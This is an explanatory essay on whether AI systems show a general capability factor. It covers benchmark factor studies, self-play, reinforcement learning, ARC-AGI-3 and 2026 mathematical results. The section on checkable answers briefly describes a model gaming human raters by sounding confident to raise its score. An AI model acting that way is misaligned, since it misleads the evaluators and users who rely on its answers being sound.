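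*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with better vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, and vice versa, which mutualism predicts and the single-ability theory doesn't. But the study covered only two abilities, and something it didn't measure, such as a good school, might have contributed to both.

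Each theory also has a weakness. A century of research hasn't produced agreement about what g is. Critics of Thomson's theory note that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, which is surprising if every task uses a large random sample of the mind. Critics of mutualism argue that g is already stable at age three, before the abilities have had much time to strengthen each other, although van der Maas and colleagues dispute this. They think all three explanations could be partly right.

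### Other animals

Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice, and Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found one in orangutans, dogs and deer. We wouldn't expect to find g in other species if it came only from schooling or from how people design tests. In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart and colleagues concluded that the results for rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still need to show that the factor measures intelligence, especially in primates.

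Finding g in mice doesn't show that mice have a single general ability. An animal's score depends on more than its ability, so a calm, hungry mouse may do better in every maze than a frightened one that has just eaten. The explanations based on overlap and mutual help also apply to animals.

### Early studies of language models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models.

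Burnell and colleagues concluded that the models' capabilities are "not monolithic". Yet their three factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could sit above them, as g does in the standard model of human abilities. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which suggests a trade-off.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, far higher than in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected four narrower groups of abilities but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. The tests were less varied than those given to people. Nine of the 12 used questions from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac left open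 whether the factor reflects intelligence or only how much a model has already learned.

Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used the scores of about 100 public models to study how performance improves with scale. Three components captured about 97% of the variance on standard benchmarks. Within each family of models, these components rose predictably with the computing power used in training, so the researchers could use smaller models to forecast how larger ones would do on harder tasks.

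This is all early work on models far weaker than today's. It also measures whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is different from how many kinds of task a model can do. If we tested a hundred chess programs of varying strength on openings, endgames and puzzles, we would probably find a strong general factor, even though the programs could only play chess. And a group of equally capable systems with broad abilities might show no general factor, because there would be no differences between them to correlate.

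### Epoch's index and what it leaves out

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Anson Ho and colleagues. It has to compare old and new models that are rarely tested on the same benchmarks, because a benchmark becomes useless once every new model gets nearly everything right.

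The solution is to stitch benchmarks together through the models that took more than one. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between them. In a simplified version, a gap of 0 gives a score of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Suppose these are the results:

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
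|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 3 |

Model B's scores show that the new test is 2 units harder than the old one. Model C is 1 unit above the new test's difficulty, so it's 3 units above Model A, even though the two models took no test in common. We would expect Model C to score about 95% on the old test.

This method assumes that a single number can describe a model, so the existence of the index isn't evidence for a general factor. The index predicts individual benchmark scores well, which is better evidence. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between those from the same category.

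*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of each step on such a scale depends on the modelling assumptions. A steady rise in the index therefore doesn't show that intelligence, in any deeper sense, is rising steadily.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what a single capability score leaves out. In the data behind the index, the first component explained about half of the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at using a computer to carry out long tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

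The analysis contrasts two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things. The benchmark scores could look nearly the same in both worlds. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding and computer use didn't make its models equally exceptional at mathematics.

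### Factor studies from 2026

Newer studies still find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. It treats this as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six domains of creativity, and a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance. After it controlled for fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), the figure was still 76.8%. This suggests creativity scores don't depend only on reasoning. However, the models also differ in knowledge, size and training, which could raise all six scores together.

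Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the general factor is getting weaker. It explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers specialising in different ways. That's plausible, but each period included only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could make a large difference. Krakauer describes his results as provisional.

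He also removed the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models improve at some tasks at the expense of others. But most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. If we subtract a student's average mark from each of five marks, the results must add up to zero, so if one is high, others must be low. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation after this step will be about −0.25, whether or not models make trade-offs.

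The table compares the main results. The studies used different methods, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66%, by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75%, by one factor |
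| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, by one component |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | 81.5%, by one factor |

The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict between the one-factor and three-factor results as a sign that these studies don't meet the conditions for reliable factor analysis. One condition is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different one.

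### Why models' scores rise together

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Language models' scores on different benchmarks can correlate for a similar reason, since newer models are usually trained with more computing power, more and better data, and better methods. In Krakauer's data, release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. If release date explained 60% of the variance on each of two benchmarks that otherwise had nothing in common, their scores would still correlate at 0.6.

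Krakauer tested this by subtracting the trend over time from each score. Across 19 models, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive, so release date isn't the whole explanation. But subtracting the trend doesn't correct for differences in training budget, which can be large even between models released in the same week. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, and they had no data on how much text most of the models were trained on.

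A statistical correction for budget may remove too much. If more computing power makes a model better at law, chemistry and poetry with no extra work on any of them, that's a form of generality. The correction would remove this effect along with gains that don't reflect generality, such as those a richer company gets by buying better training data for all three.

The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. These studies cover language models, which developers design to do many things. Chess engines and AlphaFold would score near zero on everything outside their specialities, so adding them to the sample would lower the correlations. The general factor describes the systems companies have chosen to build, and other designs might not share it.

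### Scoring AI on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a higher standard than the median person. It divides cognition into ten broad abilities, adapted from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, and scores each out of 10. A system must score the full 100 to count as AGI.

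| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but couldn't remember a conversation from the day before. These scores are out of date, since much stronger models have come out and the definition's website still listed only these two in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, but would still score below 100.

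The total also depends on how we combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalises uneven profiles and gives GPT-5 about 24%. Multiplying the ten scores together would be stricter still and give it zero, because it scores zero on long-term memory. None of these methods is uniquely correct, but a system with no long-term memory would struggle in most jobs, however good it was at mathematics.

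Models can have such a jagged profile even though their scores correlate strongly, because correlations depend on how models compare with each other, while the profile depends on how they compare with people. If three models scored 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics and 1, 3 and 5 in memory, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, although every model was far better at mathematics. If all three scored zero in memory, memory would not affect the factor analysis, because the scores would not vary.

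### Predictions above the human level

A strong general factor helps predict how existing kinds of AI system will perform on other tests. If a new language model beats its rivals in mathematics and coding, it will probably beat them on a science exam too. We can make such predictions without knowing why the scores correlate.

The pattern may not continue far above human level. Shoe size predicts vocabulary among children but hardly at all among adults, because vocabulary keeps growing after feet stop. AI abilities could similarly become less correlated if some kinds of training reached their limits before others. For example, training in mathematics can use proof checkers, but nothing comparable exists for writing a novel or negotiating a treaty. Proposals to regulate AI by a single number, such as pretraining loss, would have to allow for this possibility.

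Most tests also have a maximum score, so they can't measure improvement beyond it. Under the Hendrycks definition, a system that matches a well-educated adult in mathematics gets 10 points, and one that proves theorems nobody else could gets no more. IQ has a related problem because it's a ranking. An IQ of 100 is average and every 15 points is one standard deviation, so the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. That figure follows from how psychologists define the scale, so it isn't evidence of how intelligent a mind could be.

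To find out whether one ability drives the others, researchers have to intervene. They can train a model on one subject, change nothing else, and measure whether it improves at other subjects.

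## Evidence from training experiments

Developers decide what an AI system learns from, so they can run experiments that nobody could run on people. They can withhold every human example and see how good the system gets, or compare a system built for one task with one trained on many. The results help show whether learning stops at the level of the human teachers, and whether training on many tasks makes a system worse at each one.

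### Go without human games

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned first from thousands of human games and then by playing against itself. AlphaGo was better than the people it learned from, but nobody knew how much of its skill depended on their games.

Google DeepMind (2017) then announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and trained without human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses both to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of the game, which makes the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without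 help from humans* (2017).

The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of games.

| System | Learned from | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016 version) | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 | 60–0 online against top professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

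DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. A system can therefore get better at predicting what experts do and still fall behind at winning.

AlphaZero, also from 2017, used the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero must therefore have been much better at choosing which positions to examine. Critics said Stockfish had played with too little memory and an awkward time limit,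 but AlphaZero won a 1,000-game rematch with 155 wins and 6 losses.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game-playing program can be both general and strong. The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go. These results show that human play is not a ceiling in these games, but they provide little evidence about whether one system can be good at many things.

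Self-play also has two advantages that most training lacks. When a program plays itself, one side nearly always wins, so even a beginner produces examples of success to learn from. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. A program that tried to prove theorems by typing random symbols would have neither advantage.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Language models begin with human examples, but they can do better than the people they imitate if they combine what many people know. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 11 judges, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Voting wouldn't help if the judges always made the same mistakes.

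Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on text records of online games between players rated below a chosen limit. The models learned to predict the next character in each record, without being given the rules or told which moves were good.

The result depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move, blunders included, with the probability it assigns to a player making that move. Near 0, it almost always picks the move with the highest probability, which amounts to a vote among the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, an imitator at temperature 1 can't do better than the best person it learned from. With the temperature near 0, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about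 1500.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training games were less varied. Weaker players make many different mistakes, which cancel out in a vote, so a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who sometimes slips. That isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one, perhaps because 1500-rated players mostly miss the same things. Players in the stronger groups did vary less in their choice of moves, which supports this explanation, but the measurements cover only positions that came up often.

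Imitation can also combine different people's expertise. Imagine five specialists who answer questions with ten options each. Each specialist knows a different field perfectly and guesses in the other four, so each gets 28% right overall. In any field, the right answer gets 28% of their combined answers on average and each wrong answer gets 8%. An imitator that always gives the most common answer would therefore get every question right. Real experts share some misconceptions, so the gain would be smaller.

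Zhang and colleagues stress that they found that a model can remove errors, but found no evidence that it can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Removing errors would let an imitator outperform each individual it learned from, but would not let it find a move that none of them would have considered.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning can in principle go further, because it rewards whatever works. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles before and after reinforcement learning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

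The trained models did better than the original models (called base models) with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
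|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average with 1 attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Training made the model much more reliable on Problem A but eliminated its rare successes on Problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. To check whether the base models were just guessing, they examined 25 very difficult problems that one base model had solved, and found that it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

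Some 2026 experiments support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve each within 64 attempts. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random. All three groups scored about 80% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, on longer puzzles, the models that knew both methods learned which one suited each puzzle and scored at least 95%, while the others levelled off at around 50% to 60%. None of the models invented a method it hadn't been taught.

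In other experiments, models have found new methods. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on an artificial language in which certain strings of letters can be replaced by shorter ones. They then gave it problems that were too long to solve one replacement at a time within the space allowed for an answer. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could usually solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several replacements into one valid step, although its training data contained only single replacements and its reward depended only on the format and the final answer. They found a similar result with an ordinary language model that simplified logic circuits.

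A model that becomes more reliable at steps it already knows can appear to gain a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this point about long chains of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time, which makes it far more useful for the problem even though it has learned no new steps.

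Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on these problems didn't increase the number the models could solve, given 128 attempts at each. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base models could occasionally solve, did help them solve more problems, including ones with 15 to 20 operations. The models also needed some exposure to a subject during pretraining. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer skills to another type of story when such stories made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but succeeded at 1%.

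This pattern fits how the training works. A common method has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each score with the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores above the average, so training makes it more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learned a new action once it had seen enough groups in which that action succeeded, and that researchers could calculate before training how many such groups it would need.

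One way around this is to give credit for partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that with frequent and correct rewards, models can learn behaviour that the base model had almost no chance of producing. Another way is to provide a few worked examples. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of their ability, trained them with reinforcement learning, and repeated this twice. The share of test problems the models could solve in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But a teacher has to supply the solutions, which will be difficult once a model is better than every available teacher.

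Even the pessimistic view of reinforcement learning doesn't imply a ceiling at human level. If a base model can produce a proof that no person has found, but only once in 1,000 attempts, training can make such proofs routine, and the improved model may then occasionally find something harder. AlphaGo Zero improved from random play in this way. Most of these studies used small models and modest amounts of training, so they can't show how far much larger training runs can go.

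### Why checkable answers help

All of this training relied on scores that a program could calculate. Such a program can mark millions of attempts cheaply and reward solutions that no person would have found. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026.

Essays and business plans usually have to be scored by human raters or by a model that imitates them. Raters miss insights they don't recognise, and they have weaknesses that training may exploit. If they slightly prefer confident answers, for example, a model can raise its score by sounding sure of itself. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the standard method as fundamentally limited to tasks with checkable answers. It tries to teach reasoning from expert demonstrations instead, which again raises the question of how a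 model could surpass the experts.

Checkers can also miss mistakes, since a program can pass every test and still contain a bug, and a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) responds to Yue and colleagues by counting an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, it argues, reinforcement learning does improve models' reasoning, even though the training rewards only the answer.

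### Specialists and generalists in programming contests

OpenAI has compared a specialised system with a more general one in competitive programming, where contestants write short programs to solve difficult puzzles. The specialised system, o1-ioi, was OpenAI's general reasoning model o1 with extra training on programming. It also used a strategy people had designed for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary school students. It wrote 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked the groups to choose up to 50 solutions to submit. The later general model, o3, had no such strategy. The table gives the results from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), including ratings on the contest website Codeforces.

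| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | not given |
| o1-ioi (specialised) | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 (general) | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal at the 2024 olympiad required about 360 points. The specialist reached 362 only when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. The general model, o3, also worked out part of the human strategy for itself. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was correct, o3 often wrote a slow but simple one and compared their answers.

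This wasn't a fair test of generality, since o3 had much more training. Specialising o1 was worthwhile at the time, as it raised the model's rating by 541 points, but o3, the next general model, scored another 510 points higher. A company may therefore get better results now by specialising its current model, but the next general model may overtake it.

Hand-designed strategies can still help general models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. The researchers used it to generate many solutions, then grouped them by behaviour and ranked them, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. So the best system for a contest may be a general model combined with a strategy designed for that contest.

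### Mathematics and proteins

Olympiad mathematics moved from specialised systems to general models in a single year. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. AlphaProof used AlphaZero's learning method to write formal proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

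In 2025, an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini read the same problems as the students, wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the 4.5-hour limits, and scored 35, enough for gold. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. Google had given its model extra training on mathematics and some advice about olympiad problems, so the model wasn't purely general, but Google no longer needed a separate system for geometry.

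Protein folding is the best example of specialized models outperforming general ones. AlphaFold 2 set the standard in 2020 with a network designed around the geometry of molecules and trained on about 170,000 known protein structures. AlphaFold 3, also a specialized model, extended this in 2024 to DNA and other molecules that proteins interact with. No general language model had a comparable record at the time.

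The difference may come from the training data. Books and websites contain a lot of mathematical reasoning, much of which is also useful in programming and science, but little of the detailed information that determines a protein's shape. A general model can also run AlphaFold as a tool, just as biologists do. For many purposes, including dangerous ones, whether a system can get the right answer matters more than whether it works out the answer in its own network.

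### Interference between tasks

LeCun and his co-authors cite negative transfer, or interference between tasks, in favour of specialists, and experiments show that it does happen. In 2019, Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook trained models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 improved performance on languages with little text, because training on related languages carried over to them. Beyond 15, performance fell across all the languages, since each had a smaller share of the model. The drop was smaller in larger models, which suggests that much of it comes from limited capacity.

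A mixture-of-experts model reduces this conflict. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token, so tasks that would otherwise interfere can use different experts. The model can also store much more than it uses for each token. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts per layer and uses four at a time, so it uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token.

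LeCun and his co-authors make an exception for specialised internal parts like these, so the design helps the case for general systems. The word "expert" is a little misleading, though. The developers of Mixtral, an early open model of this kind, looked for experts in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no clear pattern. The router's choices seemed to depend more on grammar and formatting.

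A generalist also has to combine its skills, and learning them separately may not be enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to make one change to a list or similar structure, such as inserting a number, with models trained to make a sequence of changes. Training on sequences helped with both single changes and mixed sequences, but training on single changes hardly helped with mixed sequences. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) also found that small models could master every step of a task and still fail to learn the whole task by reinforcement learning, because they never happened to complete it. A few examples of complete solutions were often enough for learning to start. A long list of separate skills is therefore weak evidence that a system could do a job that combines them.

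### People in an unfamiliar game

Controlled experiments can also test how general human learning is. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, asked people to finish a simple game without instructions. The player had to climb ladders, avoid enemies and spikes, and take a key to a door. Separate groups of 120 people each played versions with the same layout and rules but different graphics.

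| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved around almost at random, and many gave up before finishing. Much of what looks like fast learning in the original game must therefore come from prior knowledge, such as knowing that keys open doors and spikes hurt. This supports Chollet's insistence on accounting for what a learner already knows.

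Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, people assumed a princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her, and a program that moved at random earned almost four times as much.

But people still learned far more efficiently than the AI of the time. In a smaller game, they needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the unfamiliar ones. A reinforcement learning program needed about four million with either. It had no expectations about keys or ladders, so the unfamiliar graphics didn't slow it down. Even with those graphics, it needed about 600 times as many actions as people did, although people still knew how arrow keys and gravity usually work. Human learning depends heavily on prior knowledge, but that knowledge applies to a very wide range of situations.

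### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, now tests AI systems on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the player gets no instructions and must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge, so a player can't succeed just by having read a lot. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it uses compared with people.

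ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* tested 458 members of the public and found that at least two people finished each game. This is what ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can. In the 25 games with published results, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. Everyone finished the easiest game, while only 2 of 14 people finished one of the hardest.

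Models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 62.7% is probably the fairer comparison with the earlier models, but both results are far higher than the earlier scores.

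In the set-up that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. ARC Prize had originally compared models with the second-best person, a much harder standard. The test also doesn't count the calculation a model does before each move, which can be extensive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, far more per game than ARC Prize paid its human players.

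This still weakens Chollet's claim that people are close to the best possible efficiency at learning. If a model can learn these games with half as many actions as the typical successful player, that player wasn't near the minimum. The best players might be closer. One could also reply that GPT-6 Astra had far more prior experience than any person, which would lower its score under his formula, but no one can calculate by how much.

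The 2018 program had to learn everything about a game from scratch, whereas GPT-6 Astra had already undergone a huge amount of training and wrote compact notes about the rules as it discovered them. Models, like people, seem to become quick learners by first learning a lot about other things. ARC Prize says the result isn't proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Tasks without a clear score

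Nearly every experiment in this section used tasks with a winner, a correct answer or a final level. Researchers choose such tasks because they need a score to train a model with reinforcement learning and to measure its progress. The results are therefore likely to overstate how easily AI can surpass people at work where people don't agree on what counts as success, such as raising a child, settling a political dispute or deciding which scientific question is worth ten years of effort.

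Some of these tasks do have outcomes that can be scored, but only after a long wait. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. A chief executive might see the results of five or six major strategies in a career, and those results would depend on luck, competitors and the economy. An AI learning to run companies would face the same shortage of examples unless it could simulate the market accurately or apply what it had learned from other tasks.

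## Evidence from what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

Controlled experiments hold most things fixed, but their tasks are usually small and artificial. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems also attempted much work that people wanted done anyway, such as research mathematics, freelance projects and forecasts of world events. Their results were far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Whether a result counts as above human level often depends on which people we compare it with.

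### Open problems in mathematics

For an open problem, the human reference group is everyone who has tried to solve it, which for a famous problem means a whole research field over several decades.

In July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. One version of the conjecture concerns rules that turn three numbers into three new ones using only addition and multiplication. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks small volumes. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that it never sends two distant points to the same place either.

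The mathematician Terence Tao explains the counterexample on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With x, y and z for the starting numbers, it is

$$\begin{aligned} F(x,y,z) = \big(&(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy), \\ &y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy), \\ &2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big) \end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the rule sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check this by hand. For example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second point.

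Finding the example was much harder than checking it. The longest terms in the three formulas multiply seven variables together, counting repeats, so the determinant could have up to 1,330 terms. All of them except the constant have to cancel, and the formulas have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example.

Mathematicians have since worked out why the example works, and the main idea is school algebra. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression, so three different pairs produce the same cubic. But a small change to a pair can't swap one factor for another, so neighbouring pairs produce different cubics. The hard part is to reduce this to a rule on three numbers, and Tao says he has no completely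 satisfying geometric explanation of why this is possible.

For more than 80 years, then, people had missed a three-line formula that they could have checked in minutes. Nobody needed a new instrument or more data to find it, which makes it good evidence of headroom. (The two-number version of the conjecture is still open.)

VP ≠ VNP, the result that the permanent of a matrix is much harder to compute than the determinant, is a different case because people already had an elaborate plan for proving it. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had proposed using advanced geometry and the mathematics of symmetry, as a first step towards proving P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of that geometry. The proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalisation, which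 Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book" and which Turing used in his proof about halting programs.

Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n matrix grows at least as fast as

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant c. OpenAI's proof, released later the same day, has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power nᵏ is the same as 2 to the power of k log n, so if c is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the bound overtakes nᵏ once log n exceeds k³. For n⁵, this happens when n has 38 digits. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the true figure could be far higher than the bound. Fortnow considers this the most important result of 2026 in his field so far, but he thinks P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine".

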